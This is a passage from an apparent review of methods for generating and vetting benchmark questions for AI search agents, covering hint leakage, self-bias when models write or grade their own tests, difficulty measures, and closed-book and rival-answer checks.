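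The clue about brass hinges also singles out one supplier, but it weakens the test more than the invoice and refund clues do. The agent can look up the hinges directly, but it has to open the payments to check the invoice and the refund. A clue spoils the test when it lets the agent answer without using the ability that the test is supposed to measure.

The difficulty of a search question depends heavily on its most distinctive clue. Suppose an encyclopedia has a million biographies and each clue fits one person in a hundred. A single clue leaves 10,000 candidates. Four independent clues would all fit another person in only about one question in a hundred, so the answer is almost certainly unique, even though no clue comes close to identifying the person by itself. If the writer adds a fifth clue that fits only five people, the solver can find those five and use the other clues to choose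 among them. The fifth clue makes the answer slightly more certain to be unique and the search much easier.

A generator is likely to miss this because it works from the biography, where every detail looks equally available and a rare one may seem like a good way to make the question precise. A test maker can find such clues by searching for each detail separately. But removing too many leaves a question that only a solver with the writer's pages could answer, such as the Search Self-play question about the "earliest-born individual".

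### Keeping the answer from the model that writes the question

In *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026), ordinary code works out each answer from a log of events, and the model that words the question never receives that answer. GroundEval tests agents that search a company's records, and checks both whether they answered correctly and whether they used permitted evidence. The questions include whether an employee could have known something by a certain date, whether one event would have happened without another, and whether somebody wrote an expected document.

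A language model then puts each question into words. It receives only surface details, such as the person, the date, the type of event and a style of phrasing, along with an instruction to stay neutral. A filter rejects the wording if it contains the answer, a document's identifier or a phrase that suggests what should have happened. It also rejects hypothetical questions that only restate their own premise and outcome. If the filter keeps rejecting the model's wording, GroundEval uses a fixed template instead.

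Other rules are meant to prevent patterns in the questions and answers. The program limits how many questions concern any one person or type of event, and it shuffles the finished set. For questions about what an employee could have known, the answer is yes in half the cases, no in a quarter because the employee lacked access, and no in a quarter because the document did not exist yet. The program also includes some existing documents in the questions about expected documents, because otherwise every answer would be no.

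This design would have prevented the leak about the brass hinges, because the wording model would have been given the topic of the question, a supplier and a double payment in March, but not what the invoice was for.

The drawback is that the wording model can't check whether its question still fits the answer. If it shortened the request to "Which supplier did we pay twice in March?", it couldn't detect that three suppliers now fit. A separate checker with the full database could catch this. The checker would have the privileged hint, but it would have little opportunity to leak the answer if it could only accept or reject questions.

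A model that hasn't been given the answer can also write a misleading question. One of GroundEval's questions asks whether anyone created a page involving an employee called Jamie in the company's wiki on 2 March 2026 and, if not, which step was missed. The second part suggests that the page doesn't exist, but it does. The tested agent answered that there was no such page. Its main error was never opening the page, and nobody knows whether the question's phrasing contributed to the wrong answer.

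The surface details in a question, such as the date, also narrow the agent's search. The test company's log has 22,530 events over 60 days, or about 375 a day, so an agent that knows only the date can ignore more than 98% of them. But the question needs some detail of this kind to identify the event.

Flynt ran one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 96 questions with and without tools. The table gives its average scores, where 1 is perfect.

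| What the question asks | Questions | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this person have known? | 30 | 0.200 | 0.214 |
| Would it have happened without the earlier event? | 27 | 0.220 | 0.063 |
| Does the expected document exist? | 39 | 0.487 | 0.359 |

The model scored lower with tools than without them on two of the three question types. Flynt attributes the model's scores without tools on the first two types largely to patterns in the questions' wording, and treats a small gap between scores with and without tools as a sign that the question generator may need tightening. By that standard, GroundEval's own questions need more work, despite the precautions.

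However, the scores alone don't prove that the wording leaks. On the questions about documents, 0.487 is close to what a solver would get by guessing yes or no. Tools can also lead an agent into mistakes that a guesser avoids. One question asked whether people would have written a summary of outside contacts if colleagues had not first opened an incident. The agent found the incident record but not the linked discussion, and wrongly concluded that the summary and the incident were unrelated.

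A solver without tools might assume that two events are connected whenever a question mentions them together. That would often be right, because the program builds these questions from causal links in its log. Flynt doesn't describe balancing yes and no answers for this type, so the pattern may come from how the program selects the questions. Running the model without tools on the fixed templates as well could help settle this. If it did just as well on them, the wording model would not be the cause. The test would need more questions, though, because the gap on the questions about documents is only about five out of 39.

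### Telling a model to keep a secret

A simpler approach would be to give the generator everything and tell it not to reveal the answer. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) gave solvers a similar instruction. They trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter models to serve a shop's customers and to plan trips. During training, a model could see either the full tool calls, the tool names or a short summary from a stronger model's successful run.

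The prompt marked this information as secret and told the model never to mention it. The version with tool calls also warned of a penalty. Penaloza and colleagues report in an appendix that the instruction did not work.

They measured leaks with a list of ten words and phrases, including "secret", "privileged" and "hint". A run counted as a leak if any of these appeared in the model's messages. The share of leaking runs rose during training with all three kinds of information, and was highest when the model saw only the names of the tools. They then deducted 0.1 from the model's reward for each occurrence, on a scale where a run earns between −1 and 1. This lowered the share slightly and had no noticeable effect on how well the model did its tasks. They graph the leak rates but don't state percentages. When they tested the 8-billion-parameter model without the secret information, the share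 did not rise as training went on.

Counting words is a crude way to measure leakage. In one published run, a model planning a trip writes "avoid mentioning hints" in its reasoning. If the detector also scans the reasoning, it would count this reminder as a leak, even though its purpose is to prevent one. The detector would also miss a model that copied an order number from the secret section without comment. The experiment therefore shows that models often mentioned the hint when told not to, but it does not measure how much of the hint's content they passed on.

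In the same paper, the researchers produced the short summaries by asking each model to describe a successful run in two or three sentences of plain text, a task closer to what a generator does. One model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, consistently returned the run itself or its list of tool calls, so they left summaries out of its training. A generator that did this would put the solution in the question.

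These are small models, and a larger one would probably follow both instructions more reliably. But a generator can follow an instruction not to reveal the answer and still leak it through its choice of detail. For example, it can mention brass hinges, which point to the supplier, without naming the supplier, and it may not identify that detail as a giveaway. Withholding the answer from the model that writes the question is therefore a stronger safeguard than an instruction. A text filter is still useful for catching names and record numbers, and it works whether or not the model follows the instruction.

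### Hints stored beside the question

Hidden information can also reach an agent from the file that holds the question. OpenAI selected the tasks of SWE-bench Verified from a larger test, SWE-bench, which takes its tasks from bug reports on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss software. Each task's record includes the report's text and a separate field called `hints_text`. According to the dataset's description, this field holds the comments posted on the report before the date of the first saved change in the fix.

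The cut-off excludes discussion of the finished fix, but programmers often work out a solution in the comments before anyone implements it. A comment may name the faulty function or even include a proposed fix. It may also supply a requirement missing from the bug report, which could make an otherwise impossible task solvable. A programmer assigned to the bug would normally read the whole discussion, so it is realistic to show an agent the comments. But this makes the test easier than showing only the report, at least on tasks with helpful comments.

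SWE-bench's public leaderboard requires entrants to confirm that their system does not use the hints field. This makes scores more comparable, but compliance depends on each entrant's software. If a program copies the whole task record into the agent's prompt, it includes the comments in the hints field, and the mistake would show only in the log of the agent's run, not in the score. Keeping the request in a separate file, as Wang and colleagues do, makes this mistake less likely.

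## Whether measured difficulty holds for other models and for human-written tests

A pass rate depends on both the question and the solver. A question that one model fails may be easy for another, and a generator may write questions that suit its own abilities. Most research on this problem uses plain text tasks such as mathematics, reading and translation. Fewer studies test agents with tools, but two that do are *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) and *GRADS* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026).

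### How much a model gains on its own questions

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, define self-bias as the advantage a model has on a test it wrote, compared with a human-written test of the same subject. One test may simply be easier than the other, so they first divide the model's score by the average score of a group of reference models:

self-bias = (model's score ÷ reference average, on its own test) − (model's score ÷ reference average, on the human-written test).

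Suppose the model and the reference group both score 50% on the human-written test, which gives a ratio of 1. On the model's own test, the group scores 60% and the model 66%, so the ratio is 1.1 and the self-bias is 0.1. Seven models wrote tests for the experiment, and their average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

The human-written tests are an imperfect standard. A statistical check found signs that two of the seven models had seen the mathematics test in training and that four had seen the language test. Having seen a test would raise a model's score on it and hide some of the model's self-bias.

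To find the sources of the bias, Yuan and colleagues let each model supply only one part of a test.

| Part the model supplied | Bias in mathematics | Bias in language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Topics, with wording and answers from another model, o3-mini | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Answer key for human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |

Answer keys matter most because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose model A gives the same wrong answer to a question 90% of the time and the right answer 10% of the time, while model B does the reverse. If A writes the key, A's answers will match it 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and B's only 18%, so the worse model will score higher. Yuan and colleagues prove that, on average over a group of models, a model's answers match its own keys at least as often as they match keys from the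 whole group.

They attribute 67% of the bias in mathematics and 80% in language understanding to the keys, calculated as shares of the sum of the figures for the three sources. In mathematics that sum is 0.137, more than the total self-bias of 0.103, so the sources overlap and the shares are approximate.

The researchers then tried several remedies, and the table gives the results for mathematics from a larger set of runs. The last column shows how closely the reference models' scores on the generated test tracked their scores on the human-written one, where 1 is a perfect match.

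| Version of the generated test | Self-bias | Correlation with human-written test |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| Topics drawn from all the generators' lists | 0.118 | 0.79 |
| Questions reworded by randomly chosen generators | 0.107 | 0.80 |
| Keys revised after seeing other models' answers | 0.111 | 0.83 |
| All three remedies | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| All three, with several generators' tests pooled | 0.022 | 0.92 |
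| The same, with more weight on generators that agree with the pool | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Revising the keys addressed the largest source of bias but removed little of it, probably because few keys improved. By o3-mini's judgment, the share of correct keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

Most of the reduction in self-bias came from pooling questions from several generators, and much of that effect is dilution. If three generators contribute equally, each writes only a third of the test, so a self-bias of 0.100 should shrink to about 0.033. The measured figure was 0.031. Pooling makes the overall score fairer, but any one question may still favour the model that wrote it.

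### When the same model also marks the answers

In *SILENCER*, an answer either matches the key or doesn't. Translations and other open-ended answers need a judge, which can have its own bias. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote texts in four languages with relatively little written material, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated the texts into English.

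Xu and colleagues define self-bias as the average rank a model gives itself among the three models, minus the average rank the other two give it. First place counts as 1, so a negative number means a model ranks itself higher than its peers rank it. This measures disagreement between models, and the peers may be wrong too.

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
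| Writes the texts, while a separate program scores the translations | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Judges translations of human-written texts | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Writes the texts and judges the translations | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

When a model did both the writing and the judging, it ranked itself first. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. The combined bias is larger than the bias from writing alone, but for Gemini and GPT-4.1 it is smaller than the bias from judging human-written texts. Those texts were different, so the results are not strictly comparable, and only Claude's clearly show the biases compounding.

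The researchers trace the writing bias to repetitive text. By their measure, 22.3% of Gemini's texts were badly repetitive, and Gemini was better than the other models at turning its own garbled texts into clean English. When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, the bias was small and went in both directions.

Keeping only the 50 most varied of each model's 200 texts also reduced the bias. When a separate program did the scoring, GPT-4.1's bias was −0.20 on these texts, compared with −0.24 on a random 50 and −0.30 on the 50 most repetitive. But when GPT-4.1 judged the translations too, choosing varied texts made almost no difference.

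### Why a correct answer key is not enough

A privileged hint can remove the largest source of bias that Yuan and colleagues found. In the furniture maker's accounts, the answer key, "Corrie Brassware", comes from the payment records, so it is correct whichever model writes the question.

But the same database could support thousands of questions. One generator may tend to ask about double payments and another about late deliveries, and each may choose problems that its usual approach solves well. The generator also still chooses how to word the request. In the mathematics experiment, topics and wording produced biases of 0.025 and 0.021, so a substantial part of the self-bias could remain even if every answer key were right.

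A hint can also affect the choice of topics. Xu and colleagues found that when a model had to write a reference translation along with each text, it produced texts it could translate better. The effect was largest for Gemini in Bemba, where its error score fell from 8.5 to 2.7. A generator that gets the answer from elsewhere should be less likely to avoid questions it can't answer. If a program chooses the document or record, as in GroundEval, the generator also has less control over the topic.

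### Self-bias in a test of agents

These results carry over only partly to agent tests. Many agent tests use a program to check the final state of a database, which removes the bias that comes from judging. Their requests are also usually in English, where Xu and colleagues found little bias from writing. But the generator makes more choices in an agent task, including which tools the task needs and in what order. The text studies are therefore a reason to check agent tests for self-bias, but we can't use them to predict its size.

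*DynamicMCPBench* tests agents on live tools, with tasks that several families of models wrote. It compares each model's score on tasks from its own family with its score on the rest, counting a task as solved only if all three attempts succeed. On average, models did 0.5 percentage points better on their own family's tasks, which suggests no general self-bias. But individual models differed widely. GLM-5.1 did 25.5 points better on its own family's tasks and GPT-5.4-mini 28.2 points better, while MiniMax-M3 did 19.0 points worse and Claude Haiku 4.5 did 18.5 points worse.

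This can change a ranking. GLM-5.1 scored 50.3% overall but 46.4% on tasks from other families, and the lower score puts it level with the third-placed model. Judging from these figures, its own family must have written about 15% of the tasks.

The differences may arise because GLM-5.1 benefits from a familiar style, or because its family wrote easier tasks, on which every model would do better. Dividing GLM-5.1's scores by the other models' scores on the same tasks, as Yuan and colleagues do, would separate the two explanations.

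*RankJudge* (2026) reports a cleaner experiment, changing only the generator for a text task in which 21 models judge conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the generator, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other models' ranks changed little, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. If the same holds for agent tests, the safest comparisons will be between models that had no part in writing the test.

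### Valid questions that are easier than human-written ones

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) compares generated questions directly with human-written ones by recreating parts of two reading tests. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. GPT-4 Turbo used the original tests' Wikipedia passages to write new questions and altered passages for CondaQA, and new questions with harder variants for DROP. After the researchers had improved the instructions over many rounds, one of them judged 73% of the negation questions and 89% of the quantity questions valid.

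Sixteen language-processing researchers also compared generated and human-written questions on how well they followed the guidelines, without being told which was which. They preferred the generated questions slightly more often in both tests.

Gill and colleagues then kept only the valid generated questions whose answers at least two of three people agreed on, and tested five models on both sets. For negation, the table shows how often a model answered the same question correctly for all four versions of a passage. For quantities, it shows how closely the words of the model's answers matched the answer key.

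| Model | Negation, human-written | Negation, generated | Quantities, human-written | Quantities, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the generator) | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The generated questions were easier in most cases and shorter, averaging 18 words compared with 27 in the sample the researchers measured. The models ranked in the same order on quantities. On negation, Llama fell from first to last, and models from OpenAI, which also made the generator, took the top three places on the generated questions.

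That looks like self-bias within a family of models, but the sample is too small to be sure. The percentages imply that Llama's score fell from 22 of 43 sets of passages to 16 of 44.

The large gap on quantities calls for similar caution, because the human-written sample was unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on it but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the full DROP test, close to its 84.8 on the generated questions. Requiring people to agree on the answers may also have removed some of the harder generated questions. For negation, the human-written sample was not unusually hard, and the gap is smaller and less consistent.

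Generated questions can still be hard despite these two results. The tested models read the same passages as GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote the questions, so it had no source that they lacked. AutoBencher hid its source articles from the tested models and produced questions harder than human-written ones. Keren and colleagues did the same for agents by hiding the tool sequence, but they also deliberately added complications, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having a model write the tasks.

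The study does show that a good review is poor evidence of difficulty. This matters for work like *AutoSciBench* (2026), which generates tests for science agents. Two model judges rated the quality of its tests above that of human-made ones on average, but those ratings don't show how hard the tests are for agents.

### Discarding what the generator can solve

A pipeline can make its question set harder by removing the questions that its own generator answers correctly. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) uses this method for questions that combine research with calculation. A program picks an item from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and computes an answer from the item's recorded properties. For a mountain, the answer might be the air pressure at the summit. The model gpt-oss-120b then writes a question that describes the item through clues without naming it.

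The same model tries each question ten times from memory and ten times with a browser, a Python interpreter and other tools. The pipeline discards the question if at least half the attempts in either round succeed.

This can bias the test against the generator, the reverse of self-bias. Suppose models A, B and C are equally capable, and each can solve a different random half of 1,000 questions. Removing everything A can solve leaves 500 questions, on which A scores 0% while B and C still score 50%. Real models share many strengths and weaknesses, so the effect would be smaller, but models closely related to A could also lose points.

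Lee and colleagues tested six models, but not gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5.2, which comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, answered 10.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 20.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 17.9% for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.2 did worse than Llama even though it identified the described person, place or thing more often. A weakness shared with gpt-oss-120b could explain this, but so could other differences between the models.

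To check whether the choice of filter matters, the researchers repeated the filtering with Llama 4 Maverick.

| Questions kept | Number |
|---|---|
| By gpt-oss-120b | 113 |
| By Llama 4 Maverick | 193 |
| By both | 89 |

They stress that 78.8% of the questions kept by gpt-oss-120b also survived the Llama filter. But only 46% of the questions kept by Llama survived the gpt-oss-120b filter, and Llama, the weaker filter, solved 24 questions that gpt-oss-120b had failed. So the filter model affects which questions enter the test as well as how hard they are. The 89 shared questions had identical answer keys, which was inevitable because the pipeline computes the keys before filtering. A better check would be to test the same outside models on both sets and see whether their ranking changes.

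It is also unclear how hard the final test is for agents. The filter gave gpt-oss-120b tools, but the published scoring prompt mentions none, and the error analysis describes models recalling figures from memory. The best score of 20% is therefore for a text-only task, and an agent that could look up the figures might do much better.

### Keeping what separates two chosen models

As calculated earlier, a filter that keeps only questions a solver fails also keeps questions with wrong answer keys. In *Autodata*, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) guard against this with a second solver. A generator writes questions, reference answers and scoring guides from computer science papers. A weak solver, Qwen3.5-4B, and a strong one, Qwen3.5-397B, each try every question three times, and a judge scores their answers from 0 to 1. The pipeline accepts a question only if the weak solver averages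 below 0.5, the strong solver averages at least 0.65, and the gap between their averages is at least 0.2. Otherwise the generator tries again with feedback.

| Average score | Ordinary prompting | After the feedback loop |
|---|---|---|
| Weak solver | 0.677 | 0.458 |
| Strong solver | 0.696 | 0.772 |
| Gap | 0.019 | 0.314 |

Accepted questions took 6.6 rounds on average. In 80% of the failed rounds, the question was too easy for the weak solver, and in 13%, the strong solver couldn't answer it reliably either. Many impossible questions and wrong answer keys would fall into that second group, so the rule protects against them in a way that a failure filter doesn't.

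The weak solver's low scores were not just luck. In new attempts on 100 questions from each method, the untrained weak solver scored 0.630 on the ordinary questions and 0.366 on the others. The paper reports no new attempts by the strong solver on these questions.

However, the rule builds the gap between the two solvers into the test. In the example with three equally capable models, suppose A is the weak solver and B the strong one. Keeping only questions that A fails and B solves leaves 250 of the 1,000. On these, A scores 0%, B scores 100% and C scores 50%. The test therefore can't show that the strong solver is better than the weak one, and it may exaggerate B's lead over any other model. To find out whether the questions measure a more general ability, a test maker would need to try them on models that took no part in the selection.

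Using research papers as source material can add to the problem. Kulikov and colleagues ran an automatic search for better instructions, which raised the share of questions meeting a similar rule from 62.1% to 79.6%. Under one of the new instructions, a question counts as too easy if a solver could answer it without reading the specific paper. But the solvers get only a short description of the problem, and another instruction keeps the paper's solution out of that description. Some questions may therefore ask for a detail that a solver can only remember or guess. The larger model probably remembers more papers, so part of the gap may reflect memory rather than reasoning.

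Kulikov and colleagues also allow the weak and strong solvers to be the same model, with the strong version receiving privileged information. The rule would then select the questions where the hint helps most, and these could include questions that nobody can answer without it.

All these results concern text tasks, and the questions were mainly meant for training, where a gap chosen to suit one weak model is useful. On legal questions, ordinary prompting produced a gap of 0.558, and the feedback loop reduced it to 0.415 because the weak solver was failing too often to learn. The acceptance rule would work the same way for agents and build in the same gap, though each check would require several long runs.

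### Computing difficulty from a question's structure

Researchers can also estimate difficulty without asking any model to solve the question. Lee and colleagues add the number of things a solver must identify to the number of properties it must look up. A question about one mountain's height scores 2. A question about a city's population density scores 3, because it needs both population and area.

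Accuracy falls as this complexity score rises. The six tested models averaged 18.8% on questions with a score of 2, 11.1% at 3, and 7.4% at 4 or more. But the relationship is weak for individual questions, with a rank correlation of −0.22 (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). The score counts look-ups and doesn't measure how obscure the facts are. The subject often matters more than the score. Among questions with a score of 2, the models averaged 37.5% in history and 6.0% in finance.

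Yang and colleagues measure something closer to the reasoning a question requires. Their generator searches collections of software issue reports, particle physics notes or security records, and builds a graph of the facts behind an answer. It links one fact to another only if the second can't be worked out without the first. Code finds the longest chain of these links leading to the answer, and they call its length the question's depth. Questions with a depth of up to 3 are easy, 4 or 5 medium, and 8 or more hard.

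Depth is different from the amount of work. In the double payment example, adding ten more suppliers with matching payments would require opening more records but would not lengthen the chain of reasoning.

Agents with search tools then attempted the questions. The table averages their scores over the three collections, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Solver | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
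| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The order from easy to hard was the same for every solver in every collection. This is the best evidence among these studies that a difficulty label can hold across models in an agent test. Each collection had 20 questions per level, so some of the differences between levels are uncertain. In security, for example, Qwen's scores on medium and hard questions differed by less than 0.01. Over 335 questions, depth had a rank correlation of −0.45 with Opus's scores. This is stronger than the complexity score's −0.22, but the two figures come from different tasks and scoring methods.

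Simply asking for harder questions worked less well. When Yang and colleagues removed the graph and instead told the generator how difficult to make each question, the questions became somewhat deeper, but solvers did slightly better on the "hard" ones than on the "medium" ones.

Code computes the depth, but language models decide which links are necessary. They see the evidence when they decide, so they may miss a shortcut that a solver would find. Yang and colleagues did not have people check the links. Opus 4.8 also wrote the questions and judged the answers, which could favour it as a solver, but the researchers report that the trend held with an independent judge and with an independent model building the graphs.

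Some of the measured difficulty may come from the limit on turns. Each agent had at most 25, and in separate runs the untrained Qwen model used all of them on 28% to 77% of questions, depending on the collection. A longer chain leaves fewer spare turns for wrong searches, so a higher limit might narrow the gap between easy and hard questions for weaker agents.

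## Checks before release that a question needs its tools

A difficulty label means little if agents can answer the question from memory, or if several answers fit it equally well. Builders can check for both faults before releasing a question. They usually start with checks that take few resources, which leaves fewer questions for the more intensive ones.

Many of the most detailed checks come from pipelines that make training data. *REDSearcher* (2026), *SearchArt* (2026), *Bathys* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) and *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describe how to write and filter questions for training search agents. WebDetective and AutoSciBench are tests. A test maker could also use any of the training pipelines' checks.

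The easiest check is to search the question's wording, without trying to answer it. *SearchArt* looks for phrases like "according to the given text" or "in the knowledge graph", which refer to material that the generator had but the solver can't see. The search misses faults that don't show in the wording. For example, "Which supplier did we pay twice in March?" would pass even if three suppliers fit.

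### The closed-book check

In a closed-book check, a model tries to answer a question without tools, and the builder removes the question if the model succeeds. This catches questions that a model can answer from memory, common knowledge or a clue that reveals too much. *REDSearcher* starts its checks this way. *SearchArt* has its baseline model try each question several times and keeps the question only if every attempt fails.

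A question that passes this check has only been shown to be one that the models tried could not answer from memory. Pang and colleagues gave models questions from BrowseComp, the web browsing test, without web access. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of them, while smaller open models averaged 1.5%. Screening BrowseComp's 1,266 questions with one of those smaller models would have removed about 19, and GPT-5.5 could still have answered more than 300 of the rest from memory.

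*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports an even higher top closed-book score on BrowseComp, 44.5%. It also introduces a new test meant to go beyond what models already know. Without tools, every agent scored below 2% on it. With search, agents scored 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and their BrowseComp ranking did not reliably predict their ranking on the new test. Memory probably explains part of the drop, but the new questions may also be harder to research. Either way, closed-book results go out of date, so test makers should repeat the check when stronger models appear.

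The number of attempts also matters. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026), a model tries each question ten times without tools, and the question counts as needing a tool for that model if at least one attempt fails. A question that the model gets right nine times out of ten therefore still counts as needing a tool, whereas SearchArt's stricter rule would remove it. The looser rule makes sense for deciding when a model should call a tool to be safe, but a test needs the stricter one. But the stricter rule works badly for yes-or-no questions, because a random guesser has a 94% chance of being right at least once in four attempts.

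The closed-book check also misses shortcuts that use only some of the tools. An invented furniture maker's suppliers aren't in any model's training data, so "Which supplier did we pay twice for the brass hinges?" would pass. Yet an agent can answer it with the supplier search alone. To catch this, the builder has to withhold the tools the question is supposed to test, here the two payment tools, and leave the others in place.

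*REDSearcher* does something similar for questions that include an image. It removes a question if a model can answer from the text alone, if an agent can find the answer by searching without the image, or if a model can guess the answer from the image without searching. It also rewrites text questions to require particular tools. For example, it may replace a city's name with "the city about two hours' drive west" of somewhere else to make the agent use a map service. But its closed-book check for text questions withholds every tool at once, so it can't show that the agent needs the map service and couldn't find the city in, say, a travel guide.

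### Removing one fact at a time

A question may need outside evidence but not all the evidence its writer had in mind. The automatic checks in *Demystifying Deep Search* therefore require a model to fail when it sees only the question, succeed when it also sees every fact in the planned chain, and fail when any one of those facts is missing.

The question "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" involves a chain of three facts, so the model answers it under five conditions. The last column lists ways the model could break the rule.

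| Facts the model sees | Required result | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wrong answer | It remembers the family |
| Kane's brother is Chad, Chad's stepmother is Nicole, Nicole's husband is Graham | Right answer | It can't follow the chain |
| All except Kane's brother | Wrong answer | It assumes from the surname that Kane and Chad are related |
| All except Chad's stepmother | Wrong answer | It assumes from the surname that Graham is the father |
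| All except Nicole's husband | Wrong answer | It remembers whom Nicole married |

A question is rejected if the model answers correctly in any of the four rows where it should fail. The test therefore catches facts that add nothing and answers that a model can guess from part of the chain. More attempts make the test more reliable, because a guess that works 30% of the time will be missed by a single attempt 70% of the time.

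However, the test removes a fact only from a list, and the fact stays in the encyclopedia. An agent that searches freely may find the same fact elsewhere or reach the answer by another path, as with the Belle and Sebastian song. WebDetective's masking blocks some of those paths. *CMASS* (2026), a set of tests for search agents, has a simpler safeguard, excluding any question for which a single document in the collection supplies every fact needed to answer it.

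The model got the right answer in the second row with a hint, so it doesn't show that an agent could find the facts. It is also weak evidence that the facts prove the answer. Song and colleagues rejected more than half of the questions that had met all three conditions. Common reasons included hints in the wording, chains that did not address the question, and chains with a missing logical step. Yet a model had given the expected answer from each of those faulty chains. One likely reason is that the answer is always the last name in the chain, so the model can pick it without following the reasoning.

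### Attempts with tools and no hint

The most direct way to test whether a question is discoverable is to give an agent the question and the permitted tools. Because this takes a lot of computation, *REDSearcher* runs two lighter checks first. It enters the question into a search engine and drops the question if the answer does not appear in the short extracts from the top 50 results. It then gives a model the evidence behind the question and drops the question if the model finds a clear contradiction.

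The search engine check removes questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. As a side effect, it may also remove questions that take several searches, because their answers turn up only after the second or third. The questions that pass are those for which one search brings up the answer, although the agent still has to recognize it among many other names.

Next, a strong agent attempts each remaining question several times, and the pipeline keeps the question if at least one attempt succeeds.

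*SearchArt* divides this work between two agents. After the closed-book check, the same baseline model tries the question several times with search tools. If it answers correctly at least once, the question and its answer key probably match. The pipeline prioritizes questions that the model gets right in at most half of its attempts and passes them to a stronger agent.

SearchArt also gives the stronger agent the questions that the baseline model never solves, because those questions could be either difficult or faulty. It keeps a question if the stronger agent solves it at least once. Otherwise it discards the question, because there is no evidence that anyone can solve it.

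This rule is good at removing questions that are impossible or have wrong answer keys, but it also removes sound questions that are too hard for the solver, as does the GLM-5.2 filter that Szot and colleagues used. Makers of tests for the strongest agents would do better to have people examine the unsolved questions. Pang and colleagues label the questions their solver fails "hard" and send them for another review, which checks whether each question is solvable and has only one answer.

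A check that requires only one success also lets through many ambiguous questions that an agent can pass by guessing. An agent that picks at random among the three suppliers with equal payments has an 80% chance of naming Corrie Brassware at least once in four attempts, and its average pass rate of 33% would make the request look suitably hard.

People can attempt the questions too. The annotators in *REDSearcher* had 30 minutes per question and solved 47%, while the model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 40% under the standard agent settings. The annotators' successes are good evidence that nearly half of the questions are discoverable. Their failures are harder to interpret, because half an hour is not long for a question designed to take many searches. In *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), a test of web search, people had two hours per question and solved only 22%.

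### Searching for rival answers

A rival is an answer other than the key that fits the question equally well. *EvoBrowseComp* looks for rivals among the wrong answers given by trial solvers. Six models with search tools each answer a question three times, and if more than 80% of the 18 answers are the same wrong answer, it discards the question.

This rule catches a wrong key or a rival answer that nearly every model prefers. It will rarely catch a question with several equally good answers, because at least 15 of the 18 answers have to agree. If two answers fit equally well and each attempt picks one at random, the chance that 15 or more pick the rival is only about 0.4%. With three equally good answers, as in the request about suppliers, the chance is smaller still. A lower threshold would catch more of these questions but would also discard sound ones that many models get wrong in the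 same way.

Among its questions modeled on real users' requests, *SearchArt* drops any that a strong model answers differently from one attempt to the next. This check would catch the request about suppliers, but it would also remove hard questions on which the model just makes different mistakes each time.

Chen and colleagues search for rivals directly. Their example question asks for the release year of a film with three actors, who played Ivan Locke in *Locke*, Winston Churchill in *Darkest Hour* and Charlie Croker in the 1969 film *The Italian Job*. The actors are Tom Hardy, Gary Oldman and Michael Caine, and the film is *The Dark Knight Rises*, from 2012.

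The generator chooses clues so that any two leave at least two possible years, but all three leave one film. Hardy and Oldman, for instance, also appeared together in *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy* (2011), so a solver can't safely stop after identifying them. Once the question is written, the pipeline checks every pair of clues again, using only what the wording reveals. This check resembles WebDetective's removal of facts, but removes clues from the question instead. It doesn't replace the closed-book check, since many models could probably name this film from memory.

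Two agents with web access then examine the question separately. One sees only the question and attempts it repeatedly to measure its difficulty. The other tries to solve it and looks for competing answers, and only then sees the answer key and checks the supporting evidence. If this agent knew from the start that the answer was *The Dark Knight Rises*, it might only confirm that the film fits and not check whether other films fit too.

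If the agents find a rival, the pipeline restores a missing detail. If the question is too easy, it makes the most revealing clue vaguer. After each repair, the question has to pass all the checks again, and the pipeline discards it if it still fails after a set number of repairs. Repeating the checks is sensible because making a clue vaguer can allow a rival, and adding a detail can create a shortcut.

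The method comes from Pang and colleagues, who divide the checks slightly differently. One verifier looks for a similar person or thing that also fits the question. Another, a strong model, solves the question from scratch and must reach the expected answer with a clear solution supported by sources. Each verifier covers a weakness of the other. A lucky guess can pass a check that only compares answers, and a search for other matches can find none even when the intended answer is impossible to find.

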